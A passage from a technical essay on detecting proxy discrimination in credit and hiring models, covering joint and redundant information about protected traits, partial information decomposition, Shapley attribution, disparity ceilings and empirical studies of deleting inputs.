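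The same estimated labels make the neighborhood look like a perfect proxy for race. With these labels, its AUC is 1 and its mutual information with race is 1 bit. The true values are 0.70 and 0.12 bits.

Suppose a second lender ignores the neighborhood and uses an input that has a true AUC of 0.90 and is unrelated to neighborhood among people of the same race. Of the people labeled Black, 70% are Black, and of those labeled white, 30% are Black, so the formula gives a measured AUC of 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.66. The analyst would conclude that the second lender's input reveals much less about race than the first lender's, when it reveals much more.

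Weighting would not fix the ranking. It gives the neighborhood its correct AUC of 0.70, because 30% of the rich neighborhood and 70% of the poor one really are Black. But it mixes the two races even more when it measures the other input, so that input's AUC appears to be only 0.56.

Chen and colleagues found that, in real mortgage data, thresholding usually overstated gaps in approval rates, by an amount that depended heavily on the threshold, while weighting tended to understate them. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* presents a newer method that allows outcomes to depend on address. It assumes instead that outcomes do not depend on surname among people who share a race, address and other recorded characteristics. If an analyst treated the input under test as the outcome, this assumption would be more plausible for ZIP code, but it would fail for an input such as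 an applicant's language, which can vary with surname even among neighbors of the same race.

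## Inputs that reveal protected class only in combination

Lenders mostly review inputs one at a time, looking for any that correlate strongly with a protected trait. This can fail because the protected-class information in a set of inputs isn't always the sum of the information in each one. Inputs that carry no such information individually can reveal the trait in combination, and when two inputs carry the same information, the sum counts it twice.

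### Why scores for single inputs don't add up

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans in a city divided by a river. Half of them own their homes, half live north of the river, and neither fact predicts the other. Half belong to a protected group, most of whom either own homes in the north or rent in the south.

| | Homeowners | Renters |
|---|---|---|
| North of the river | 225 of 250 belong to the group | 25 of 250 |
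| South of the river | 25 of 250 | 225 of 250 |

Exactly half of all homeowners belong to the group, and so do half of all renters, half of all northerners and half of all southerners. Each input alone has a correlation of 0 with membership and carries 0 bits of information about it. But someone who knows both can guess membership correctly for 90% of applicants. The uncertainty that remains about each applicant is

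$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

The two inputs together remove 0.53 bits of the initial 1 bit of uncertainty about protected class. All of this is joint information, meaning that neither input provides any of it alone.

Both inputs would pass a review that examines them one at a time. Fagan's summed score is 0 because both correlations are 0. Sharma's test also flags neither input, because group members make up 50% of the people with each value, the same as in the whole population.

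Real inputs can behave similarly. Weerts and colleagues give the example of location data, which can place a person in a house of worship or a women's bathroom. Neither latitude nor longitude alone would reveal much about the person's religion or sex.

Even a model that just adds up points can exploit such a pair, because a cutoff makes the combination matter. Suppose a lender gives one point for owning a home and one for living south of the river, and approves only applicants with both. It approves 225 of the 500 applicants outside the group (45%) and 25 of the 500 in the group (5%).

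Now suppose the lender instead has a single proxy recorded twice, with each applicant's district taken from both the application form and the credit file. In one district 90% of applicants belong to the group, and in the other 10% do, so each copy carries 0.53 bits. Adding the scores gives 1.06 bits, which is more than the original 1 bit of uncertainty about group membership.

| | Home and river | District, recorded twice |
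|---|---|---|
| Each input alone | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Sum of the two scores | 0 bits | 1.06 bits |
| Both inputs together | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Lost by deleting one input | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

Measuring the proxy power lost when the lender deletes an input still gives the wrong total for both pairs. It also suggests that both copies of the district are harmless.

Scores for single inputs generally set only loose limits on how much the inputs reveal together. A set of inputs reveals at least as much as its most revealing member and at most everything. In the Adult census data, Weerts and colleagues measured how much each of six inputs reveals about sex. The scores add up to 79% of the uncertainty about sex, and the largest, for a person's relationship to the head of the household, is 43%. From these scores alone, the six inputs together could reveal anywhere from 43% to 100%. The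 79% counts some information twice, because anyone listed as a husband or wife is also listed as married.

### Dividing the information into parts

Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, tries to separate these effects. It divides what two inputs reveal about a trait into four parts: the unique information in each input, the redundant information available from either, and the synergistic information available only from both together. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) gives examples. Shopping preferences may reveal something about gender that an address does not, while ZIP code and county may reveal the same thing about race. The digits of a ZIP code may reveal nothing about race separately but a lot together.

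For a trait $A$ and inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$, the parts have to satisfy three equations, where $I$ is mutual information:

$$I(A; X_1, X_2) = \text{Uni}_1 + \text{Uni}_2 + \text{Red} + \text{Syn}$$

$$I(A; X_1) = \text{Uni}_1 + \text{Red}, \qquad I(A; X_2) = \text{Uni}_2 + \text{Red}$$

Subtracting the single scores from the total leaves

$$I(A; X_1, X_2) - I(A; X_1) - I(A; X_2) = \text{Syn} - \text{Red}$$

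The result is +0.53 for home and river, which is pure synergy, and −0.53 for the duplicated district, which is pure redundancy. Adding the scores of individual inputs gives the right total only if synergy and redundancy are equal.

Even when the amounts that inputs reveal separately add up to what they reveal together, the match can be accidental. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) gives an example in which the protected trait consists of three independent yes-or-no facts, each worth 1 bit. One input contains the first fact, the second fact and a scrambled version of the third. The other contains the second fact and the key that unscrambles the third. Alone, the inputs reveal 2 bits and 1 bit, and together they reveal all 3. The sum is also 3 bits, but only because it counts the second fact twice and omits the third.

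The same cancellation explains why the shared part of explained variation, the obvious fix for Fagan's added-race score, can be negative. The formula in *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable* (2014) implies that, in information terms, the shared part is redundancy minus synergy, and R² follows the same arithmetic. In the example of immigrants with short credit histories, there was no redundancy, but knowing national origin made credit history more informative, and the shared part of −10 points measured this synergy. A shared part of 0 could mean no redundancy and no synergy, or 8 points of each, so it isn't reassuring either.

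Separating the two requires another definition, because the equations have four unknowns and there are only three of them. Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, use a popular definition of unique information:

$$\text{Uni}_1 = \min_{Q}\; I_Q(A; X_1 \mid X_2)$$

The minimum is over every hypothetical population $Q$ in which each input alone has the same relationship to the trait as in the real population. The unique information in $X_1$ is the amount it adds to $X_2$ in the population where it adds the least. For home and river, membership is unrelated to either input in one such population, so the unique information is 0. The equations then give 0 bits of redundant information and 0.53 bits of synergistic information.

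*A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs* traces the definition's practical meaning to statistical decision theory. If $X_1$ has no unique information, someone who knows only $X_2$ can do at least as well as someone who knows only $X_1$ in any decision that depends on the trait.

Other definitions produce different parts from the same data, and mathematicians have not agreed on one. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) lists the properties that researchers want from a definition and uses an automatic theorem prover to check which are compatible. No existing definition has as many of these properties as the known results allow.

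Some of the conflicts are unavoidable. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that no decomposition can have all three of these natural properties: its parts are never negative, they do not change when an analyst merely relabels the data, and they obey a chain rule, under which information about race and sex together equals information about race plus the further information about sex once race is known. An expert studying discrimination against Black women would have to give up one of these properties.

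With three or more inputs, the parts may not add up to the total. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) describes two independent coin tosses and a third input that records whether they differ. The three inputs together contain 2 bits, because any two determine the third. But the decomposition produces three parts of 1 bit each, because each fact is available either from its own input or from the other two together. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two systems with identical parts but different totals, so no formula can always recover the total from the parts. The number of parts also grows quickly, from 4 for two inputs to 18 for three and 7,579 for five.

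Opposing experts in a lawsuit could therefore agree on how much a lender's inputs reveal about race but disagree, each using sound mathematics, about how much of that information is synergy. The total is safer for comparing two models. But a lender that wants to reduce the total has to know which inputs to change, so it still has reason to use methods that divide the total among individual inputs.

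### Assigning a joint effect to single inputs

The usual method comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a team among its members. The analyst imagines adding the inputs one at a time, records how much each raises the score, and averages over every possible order. If $v(T)$ is the score of a set of inputs $T$, the Shapley value of input $i$ out of $n$ is

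$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \not\ni i} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

Shapley values always add up to the score of the full set, and two inputs that contribute equally get equal values. Averaging over orders would also remove one defect of Fagan's summed score, its dependence on which input comes first. In the example where the total was 0.07 or 0.05, the Shapley version is 0.06.

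With two inputs there are only two orders. For home ownership, with protected-class information as the score, the value is the average of what it reveals alone and what it adds to the side of the river:

$$\phi_{\text{home}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.53) \approx 0.27$$

For one copy of the district, it is

$$\phi_{\text{district}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.53) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) \approx 0.27$$

All four inputs get the same Shapley value, although deleting home ownership removes all the protected-class information in its pair and deleting a copy of the district removes none. The Shapley values add up to the correct total, but a lender cannot tell from them what deleting an input would do.

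A lender could also exploit this way of splitting credit. If it enters the district ten times under different names, each copy gets a tenth of the credit, or about 0.05 bits. Every copy might then pass a limit on single inputs, even though the model still receives all 0.53 bits.

Khodadadian and colleagues apply the Shapley method to a measure designed for discrimination. For a set of inputs $X_T$, a true outcome $Y$ and a protected trait $A$, they define

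$$v^D(X_T) = \text{Red}(Y; X_T, A) \times I(X_T; A) \times I(X_T; A \mid Y)$$

The measure is the product of three factors. The first is how much of the same information about the outcome the inputs and the trait both provide. The second is how much the inputs reveal about the trait, and the third is how much they reveal about the trait among people with the same outcome. The measure is therefore 0 whenever any factor is 0. Khodadadian and colleagues intended this, because they don't count an input as discriminatory if it is irrelevant to the outcome or unrelated to the trait.

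The third factor is harder to reconcile with disparate-impact law. Among people with the same outcome, a perfect predictor of repayment reveals nothing more about race, so its score is 0. Yet in the earlier mortgage example, a lender with perfect foresight would still approve white applicants at a higher rate than Black applicants.

Khodadadian and colleagues tested the measure on records of 5,334 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. The task was to predict who would be arrested again within two years of release, using five inputs. They calculated a Shapley value for each input's contribution to accuracy and another for its contribution to discrimination, then combined them:

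$$F_i = \phi_i^{\text{accuracy}} - \alpha\,\phi_i^{\text{discrimination}}$$

The last two columns of the table below apply this formula with two possible values of α, the weight on discrimination.

| Input | Accuracy (hundredths) | Discrimination (millionths) | Combined, α = 2,000 (hundredths) | Combined, α = 5,000 (hundredths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.79 | 6.09 | 0.57 | −1.26 |
| Prior offenses | 3.61 | 5.05 | 2.60 | 1.09 |
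| Length of stay in jail | 1.83 | 2.31 | 1.37 | 0.67 |
| Gender | 0.42 | 1.68 | 0.08 | −0.42 |
| Felony or misdemeanor charge | 0.17 | 1.39 | −0.11 | −0.52 |

When Khodadadian and colleagues retrained a neural network with one input missing, the difference between its predictions for Black and white defendants was smallest without age or without prior offenses, as the discrimination values had predicted. But the combined score depends heavily on α, which has no natural value because it converts a product of three quantities of information into one quantity. When α is 2,000, the type of charge ranks last and age is in the middle, and when α is 5,000, age ranks last.

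The table also doesn't show where each value comes from. Age might reveal race by itself, or mainly in combination with prior offenses. If home ownership and the side of the river affected repayment only through their combination, this measure would again split the credit equally between them, just as it would between two copies of that combination.

### A billion subsets

An analyst who distrusts such averages could test every combination directly. With 30 inputs there are 435 pairs, 4,060 groups of three and 142,506 groups of five. Counting groups of every size, the number is

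$$2^{30} - 1 = 1{,}073{,}741{,}823$$

At one second per test, this would take 34 years. If 1% of harmless groups looked revealing by chance, the analyst would also get more than ten million false alarms. Calculating exact Shapley values requires a score for each of these same groups, so analysts usually estimate the values from a random sample of orderings of the inputs.

Testing only pairs of inputs is feasible but incomplete, because three or more inputs can together reveal a trait even if no smaller subset of them reveals anything about it.

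Weerts and colleagues suggest shortcuts such as beam search, which keeps the most promising small groups of inputs and tries adding others to them. This works when part of a revealing combination already looks suspicious. In the river city, neither home ownership nor the side of the river looks more promising than an input chosen at random, so a beam search that starts from single inputs could easily discard both.

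A joint prediction test avoids searching through groups of inputs by training a model to predict the trait from all 30. Adding inputs never removes information, so the full set reveals at least as much about the trait as any group within it. If the best possible predictor does no better than chance with all 30, then none of the more than one billion possible groups can predict the trait better than chance.

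Nobody has the best possible predictor of protected class. An ordinary logistic regression on home ownership and side of the river would have an AUC of 0.50, the same as guessing, because it gives each input a separate weight and the best weight for both is zero. Adding a term for the combination would raise the AUC to 0.90, but with 30 inputs the analyst would have to know which of the 435 pairs to add.

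Decision trees can represent combinations, but the algorithms that build them usually choose one input at a time. Neither home ownership nor the side of the river improves the prediction by itself, so an algorithm that stops when no single split helps would make no splits. Neural networks and larger collections of trees are more likely to find the combination if there is enough data.

The test needs a predictor that can detect when inputs reveal group membership in combination, even if the lender's model is simple. Testing with the same type of model as the lender uses, as Weerts and colleagues advise, would not protect the applicants in the river city. A lender could build its two-point scorecard with a logistic regression that predicts repayment. A logistic regression that predicts group membership from the same two inputs would find nothing, even though the scorecard approves 45% of one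 group and 5% of the other.

A joint test also doesn't show which inputs the information about protected class comes from. Most sets of credit inputs predict race to some extent, and an AUC of 0.75 could come from one obvious proxy or from twenty inputs in combination. Comparing a flexible predictor with one that only adds up each input's separate effect gives a rough idea of how much of the prediction depends on combinations.

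The analyst can find the inputs responsible by deleting one input at a time and repeating the test. Thirty more tests would reveal the home and river pair, because deleting either input lowers the AUC from 0.90 to 0.50. They would miss the duplicated district, but a review of single inputs would catch it.

Even the two methods together can fail. Suppose the lender adds two more inputs, such as car ownership and type of bank account, that in combination reveal the same thing as home and river. None of the four inputs reveals anything alone, and deleting any one of them changes nothing because the other pair remains intact. The joint test still finds 0.53 bits, but the lender would have to delete at least two inputs, one from each pair, to remove that information.

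### Do real models reconstruct a protected trait?

A model trained only to predict an outcome will not necessarily use everything its inputs reveal about a trait. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that it will use this information whenever the trait helps predict the outcome in a way that no permitted input captures more directly. They write that banning the obvious proxies "simply causes AIs to locate less intuitive proxies".

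Prince and Schwarcz's main example is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars employers and health insurers from using genetic test results or close substitutes, such as family medical history or a visit to a genetic counselor. They argue that a model without this information could instead use membership in an online group for people interested in genetics. If a regulator banned that too, the model might identify people with a cancer-related gene variant from a combination of their movements, web browsing and shopping. They conclude that examining a model's inputs will often not show whether it is using a proxy.

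Suppose the lender in the river city has data on district, home ownership and side of the river. A review of single inputs would flag the district, and the lender would delete it. A model retrained on the other two inputs could still recover membership with 90% accuracy, and training would tend to make it do so if membership predicted repayment.

This last condition limits the argument. A gene variant that causes cancer predicts medical costs directly, so a health insurer's model is more accurate if it reconstructs the variant. Prince and Schwarcz think the risk is lowest when a trait predicts the outcome only because it stands in for something the firm could measure. For example, if race predicts default only because it is associated with wealth, a lender's model that includes a good measure of wealth would gain little accuracy by reconstructing race. In that case, more data could reduce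 the use of proxies. How often lending resembles the genetic example is an empirical question, and Prince and Schwarcz's examples are mostly hypothetical.

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, studied this question with data on US mortgages. They call it "triangulation" when a model reconstructs an excluded trait from the inputs it is allowed to use. According to their VoxEU summary of an earlier draft, the data covered about 10 million loans made between 2009 and 2013. They predicted default first with a logistic regression and then with a random forest, which averages many decision trees and so can find combinations of inputs. The inputs included income, credit score and loan size relative to home value, but not race.

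The random forest rated about 65% of white and Asian borrowers as less risky than the logistic regression had, but only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. Triangulation could explain the difference, but so could the random forest's greater flexibility. A low income and a large loan might be riskier together than their separate effects suggest, for borrowers of every race. If that combination is more common among Black borrowers, a model that detects it will rate more of them as risky without inferring anyone's race.

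To separate the explanations, Fuster and colleagues improved the logistic regression in two steps, first adding race as an input and then replacing the model with a random forest that also had race. If the random forest's advantage came mainly from triangulation, the first step should have produced most of the improvement, because race would no longer have to be inferred from other inputs. It produced less than 10% of the improvement on each of three measures of accuracy. Reversing the steps changed the numbers but not the conclusion.

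This is good evidence that, with these inputs, the random forest's advantage did not come mainly from reconstructing race. It fits Prince and Schwarcz's condition, since race added little to what the permitted inputs already captured.

The inputs may still reveal a lot about race, because the first step is a version of Fagan's added-race calculation and misses any proxies that the logistic regression was already using. This doesn't undermine the answer Fuster and colleagues gave, since they were asking how much more triangulation a new technology would bring. The first step also lets race shift every borrower's risk by only a fixed amount on the model's scale. If race mattered more at some incomes than at others, their method would count this as flexibility.

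The inputs could identify race almost perfectly and still pass this test if race had no bearing on default. A joint prediction test would then detect a great deal of protected-class information, while the decomposition would show almost no triangulation.

Fuster and colleagues also simulated how lenders would respond to the new predictions. The random forest made interest rates more unequal between racial groups among borrowers who received mortgages, but it helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages. People could reasonably disagree about which model was less discriminatory, depending on whether they gave more weight to access to mortgages or to interest rates.

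## Why less protected-class information need not mean less disparity

Fagan assumes that the model with less proxy power will have less discriminatory effects. Any score built from protected-class information depends on a similar assumption, which is partly true. A lender whose inputs reveal nothing about race cannot approve one race more often than another, except by chance. As the inputs reveal more, the largest possible gap in approval rates grows. But the actual gap can be far smaller, and sometimes using the input that reveals the most about race closes the gap.

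### The largest gap a set of inputs allows

As in the earlier example, 60% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants live in Eastside. Suppose a lender knows only whether each applicant lives there. If it approves only people from outside Eastside, it approves 80% of white and 40% of Black applicants, a gap of 40 percentage points. If it approves only Eastside residents, the gap is 40 points the other way. Approving everyone or no one produces no gap, and a lottery within each district produces a gap between these extremes. No policy based on this input can produce a gap of more than 40 points.

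The same reasoning works for any number of inputs. Let $p_A(x)$ and $p_B(x)$ be the shares of groups A and B that have a particular combination of inputs, $x$. If the lender approves a set $S$ of these combinations, the gap in approval rates is

$$\text{gap} = \sum_{x \in S} \left[p_A(x) - p_B(x)\right]$$

Combinations more common in group A increase the sum, and those more common in group B reduce it. The sum is therefore largest when the lender approves exactly the combinations more common in group A. Statisticians call this maximum the total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' inputs.

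It also measures how well someone could guess an applicant's group. Take any lending rule, and guess that everyone it approves belongs to group A and everyone it rejects belongs to group B. If the approval rates are $s_A$ and $s_B$, the guess is wrong for a share $1 - s_A$ of group A and a share $s_B$ of group B. Its balanced error rate (BER) is the average of the two:

$$\text{BER} = \frac{(1 - s_A) + s_B}{2} = \frac{1 - \text{gap}}{2}$$

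So the gap equals 1 − 2 × BER. Since no guess can have a lower error rate than the best possible one, BER*, no rule can have a larger gap than

$$\text{TV} = 1 - 2\,\text{BER}^*$$

For Eastside, BER* is 0.30 and the ceiling is 0.40, as before. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) proves this ceiling for every decision based on a given set of inputs. It also derives a ceiling from the uncertainty about group membership that remains once the inputs are known, so a score in bits implies one too. *FairSHAP* (2025) uses total variation distance in the same way for models that produce scores between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no decisions.

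Feldman and colleagues have a theorem that connects the ceiling to the four-fifths rule. Let β be the protected group's selection rate. If the adverse impact ratio is 0.8 or less, the other group's rate is at least 1.25β, so the gap is at least β/4. By the formula above, someone could then guess group membership with a balanced error rate of at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\beta}{8}$$

Conversely, if someone can predict the group this well from the inputs, some rule based on those inputs would violate the four-fifths rule. The mortgage lender in the earlier example approves 49% of Black applicants, so its error threshold is about 0.44. If even the best predictor of race had an error rate above 0.44, no model with the same inputs and the same approval rate for Black applicants could have a ratio of 0.8 or less.

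The guarantee is weak when few people are selected. For an employer that hires 2% of the protected group (β = 0.02), the threshold is 0.4975, barely better than guessing. Feldman and colleagues note that a company could exploit this by interviewing many members of the protected class without hiring them, which lowers β. An employer that hires 1% of white applicants and no Black applicants has a hiring gap of only one percentage point but an adverse impact ratio of 0. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) also proves that a high balanced error rate does not rule out disparate impact.

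The ceiling can sometimes show that a replacement model has a smaller gap than the current one. If the current model has a gap of 40 points and the replacement's inputs allow at most 30, the replacement's gap must be smaller. But this requires knowing the current model's actual gap, which depends on its decisions. The ceiling is also often too high to help. If the best prediction of race from a set of inputs has an AUC of 0.75, the ceiling is between 29 and 50 points. The two versions of the mortgage model have gaps of 21 and 13.5 points, so both would be below that ceiling.

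An analyst has to estimate the ceiling by training a model to predict the trait. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) proves that no classifier using the same inputs can have a gap larger than this estimate, provided that the model predicts the trait as well as possible. A weaker model can give an estimate that is too low. In the city divided by a river, a logistic regression would give an estimate of 0, but the true ceiling is 80 points.

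### An input that reveals more and closes the gap

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans. The lender can see whether each applicant has a strong or weak credit file, and may also see whether they have a record of paying rent on time.

| | Group A | Group B | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong file, no rent record | 80 | 20 | 90% |
| Strong file, rent record | 0 | 20 | 90% |
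| Weak file, rent record | 0 | 40 | 90% |
| Weak file, no rent record | 20 | 20 | 30% |

The lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying is at least 80%. If it looks only at credit files, it approves the people with strong ones. The 80 people with weak files repay at an average rate of 60%, so it rejects them all, including 40 members of group B who are as reliable as anyone it approves. With rent records, it can identify those 40 people and approve them.

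| | Credit file only | Credit file and rent record |
|---|---|---|
| Information about group | 0.12 bits | 0.44 bits |
| Largest possible gap | 40 points | 60 points |
| Approved in group A | 80 | 80 |
| Approved in group B | 40 | 80 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Share of loans that default | 10% | 10% |

The information rises because rent records are a near-perfect sign of membership in group B. The initial uncertainty about group is 1 bit. With credit files alone, the remaining uncertainty is

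$$\frac{120}{200}(0.918) + \frac{80}{200}(0.811) = 0.88 \text{ bits}$$

With rent records as well, everyone who has one certainly belongs to group B, and the remaining uncertainty is

$$\frac{100}{200}(0.722) + \frac{40}{200}(1) = 0.56 \text{ bits}$$

The result does not depend on the second model being more effective. Fagan could object that it is better for the lender, because it makes 40 more good-quality loans, and that he compares only equally effective models. But suppose the lender has money for only 120 loans and draws lots among the 160 people who qualify. On average it would approve 60 people from each group, and 10% of the loans would still default. The two models would then be equally effective. The one whose inputs reveal more about group would have no disparity, while the other would have a gap of 40 points, and a court that relied on the information score would wrongly choose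 the model with the gap.

A score for inputs is also the same for any two models that use the same inputs. With both credit files and rent records, a lender could approve only people who have a strong file and no rent record, which would mean approving 80 people from group A and 20 from group B, again with a default rate of 10%. The score is still 0.44 bits, but the gap is 60 points instead of 0. Such a crude rule would lose the lender business, but ordinary models with the same inputs can also have very different gaps because of model multiplicity.

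The usual reviews of inputs would probably exclude rent records. Sharma's test would flag them because all 60 people who have one belong to group B. However, Sharma designed the test to prevent disparate treatment and would measure disparate impact by the adverse impact ratio. Fagan's product score would rise from about 0.05 to 0.19. His added-race score, which was wrong about exact copies of race, gets this pair right, because group membership no longer helps predict repayment once the lender has rent records. *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (2024) applied a blunter rule to imitate common industry practice. It dropped race and every input whose correlation with being Black was above 0.05 or below −0.05. That removed 89 of 1,012 inputs, whether they helped or hurt Black applicants.

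Rent records are a realistic example. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, notes that credit scores reflect past mortgage payments but not rent paid on time, which is more common among minority borrowers. About 11% of US adults had no credit record in 2010, and another 8.3% had a record too thin or too old for a standard score. Gillis also cites a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finding that one lender's model using nontraditional data approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, with interest rates 16% lower on average. These figures cover all applicants, so they don't show whether racial gaps narrowed.

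### Why ignoring an input can hurt a disadvantaged group

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) examines the problem in a general model where a college, employer or lender ranks applicants and accepts the top fraction. An applicant's true qualification depends only on a list of inputs, so two people with the same inputs are equally qualified whatever their group. But fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the inputs that go with high qualifications.

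A simple rule ignores some of the inputs. It puts everyone with the same values of the remaining inputs into one cell and gives them all the cell's average qualification as their score. Deleting an input from a ranking or using a short decision tree has this effect.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for any simple rule that lumps together people with different qualifications, there is a more complex rule that does at least as well on two counts, whatever fraction of applicants the institution accepts: the average qualifications of those accepted and the number accepted from the disadvantaged group. For some fractions, the more complex rule does better on both.

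One of their examples is a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose it has 70 places and 200 applicants who look identical apart from their essays. Fifty of the 100 advantaged applicants and 20 of the 100 disadvantaged ones wrote strong essays.

| Policy | Disadvantaged share of those admitted | Strong writers' share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays and draw lots | 50% | 35% |
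| Read everyone's essays | 29% | 100% |
| Read only disadvantaged applicants' essays, admit the strong writers, then draw lots | 60% | 48% |

The third policy is better than the first in both respects, and it illustrates the proof's method, which is to move disadvantaged applicants who are better than their cell's average, or advantaged applicants who are worse, into a separate cell. But this policy treats applicants differently because of their group, so a lender that copied it would risk committing disparate treatment. The most obvious lawful improvement, reading everyone's essays, makes the class much stronger but cuts the disadvantaged share from 50% to 29%.

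The theorem therefore shows that ignoring information is never the best possible compromise between quality and equity, but it does not guarantee that an extra input will reduce disparity. Whether a group-blind rule can improve both quality and equity depends on the case. The lender with rent records can do so because the good borrowers it would miss without them are mainly in group B.

Their second theorem concerns incentives. A college that reads essays learns nothing more about merit from an applicant's group. But half of the advantaged applicants and only a fifth of the disadvantaged ones are strong writers, so a college that wants strong writers and stops reading essays has a reason to favor the advantaged group. Similarly, a model trained without an informative input can become more accurate by using the remaining inputs as proxies for group membership, so deleting one input could increase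 the model's use of proxies.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite "ban-the-box" laws, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records, as a possible example. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after such laws took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see criminal records relied more on race.

The theorems apply to one definition of simplicity, and they assume that the full list of inputs captures everything relevant about an applicant. Real lenders never have such a list. An input can also be less accurate for one group than for another, a possibility the model excludes.

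### What happened when researchers removed inputs

Gillis tested deletion on mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. The data do not record defaults, so Gillis simulated them by modeling which applications lenders had rejected and scaling the results to published default rates. Gillis then trained a random forest to predict default, using data on 2,000 borrowers with more than 40 inputs for each, and applied it to another 2,000.

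Without race as an input, the median predicted risk was still higher for minority borrowers than for white borrowers. When Gillis also removed the ten inputs most correlated with race, the gap between the medians narrowed but did not close. Part of the narrowing occurred because a model with fewer inputs distinguishes less between borrowers, so all its predictions move closer together. In a separate comparison, a model with a small set of traditional credit inputs predicted default less accurately than one with the full set.

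The inputs also predicted protected traits that Gillis had left out, including whether a borrower was older than the local median (AUC 0.84) and marital status (AUC 0.90). They predicted whether a borrower was Black more accurately than the borrower's ZIP code area did, so a lender that deleted only ZIP code, a well-known proxy, would keep most of the information about race. Because the defaults are simulated from lenders' own past decisions, the size of the gaps is weak evidence about real borrowers, and Gillis warns against using them that way. This limitation does not apply to the predictions of age and marital status.

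A legal settlement made it possible to test deletion on a large commercial system. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool takes a list of people from an advertiser and finds other users who resemble them. After the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in 2018, Facebook agreed to provide a modified tool, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, job and credit advertisements. It does not consider age, gender, relationship status, religious views, political views, school, ZIP code or whom a user is "interested in".

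Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave both tools the same lists of voters. To study gender, they used lists of 10,000 New York voters with different proportions of men and showed the same advertisement to each resulting audience. When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the advertisement through the old tool and 91.2% through the new one. When it contained only men, men made up over 99% and over 95%, respectively. The two tools also produced similar results for age.

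Sapiezynski and colleagues started with lists of 10,000 Black or white voters from North Carolina. Facebook does not report race, so they estimated how much each resulting audience overlapped with much larger samples of Black and white voters.

| Starting list | Tool | Overlap with Black sample | Overlap with white sample | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% | 45.0 points |
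| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% | 50.0 points |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% | 25.1 points |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% | 25.4 points |

In this comparison, removing the inputs did not reduce the racial difference. But when Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the test with 20 separate lists for each race, the skew was slightly smaller with the new tool. They call the racial results suggestive because most people in the audiences did not appear in the voter records.

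They also acted as an employer looking for people similar to its current staff, using a list of Facebook employees. The new tool's audience for a job advertisement was 88% men, compared with 54% for an audience based on random users.

Facebook's ad delivery system also skews audiences. With the old tool, for example, a list that was half men led to an audience of about 70% men. The skew affects both tools, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either figure alone. The audit is also a hard test for deletion. When a list contains only women, gender is the most obvious thing its members share, so reconstructing it from other inputs greatly helps a tool built to find similar people. Reconstructing race usually helps a model of default less, as Fuster and colleagues found for mortgages.

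*Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) compares how often a credit default model catches actual defaulters at different income levels. Removing income and then a proxy for it from the model's inputs still left a gap of about 2.56 percentage points, which the study links to loan size and home ownership. A logistic regression on the same reduced inputs also produced a gap, so the effect is not limited to decision trees. Income is not a protected trait, but leftover proxies pose the same problem for traits that are.

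*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) removes one input at a time from four types of model trained on mortgage data, retrains each model and measures the change in disparity. Apart from the most influential inputs, the inputs that mattered differed between types of model. A score calculated from the inputs alone would not reflect these differences.

### When deleting an input does help

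A lender may still have good reason to remove some inputs. Fagan's hiring example shows the simplest case for removal. When the employer stops using undergraduate major, it hires ten more women and its projected profit does not change. If a real employer had such an input, removing it would be a less discriminatory alternative, and no theorem about simplicity would justify keeping it.

Deleting an input can also reduce disparity when the input predicts the outcome. Suppose a lender has 100 US-born and 100 immigrant applicants, with 80 strong files in each group. Half of the immigrants' strong files show a short US credit history, and none of the US-born applicants' strong files do. Applicants with strong files repay at a rate of 78% if their history is short and 90% otherwise. Those with weak files repay at 30%. If the lender requires an expected repayment rate of at least 80%, it approves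 80 US-born applicants and 40 immigrants. If it ignores the length of credit history, strong files repay at an average rate of 87%, and it approves 80 from each group.

| | With length of history | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Information about group | 0.25 bits | 0 bits |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Share of loans that default | 10% | 13% |
| Profit (each repaid loan earns 1, each default loses 4) | 60 | 56 |

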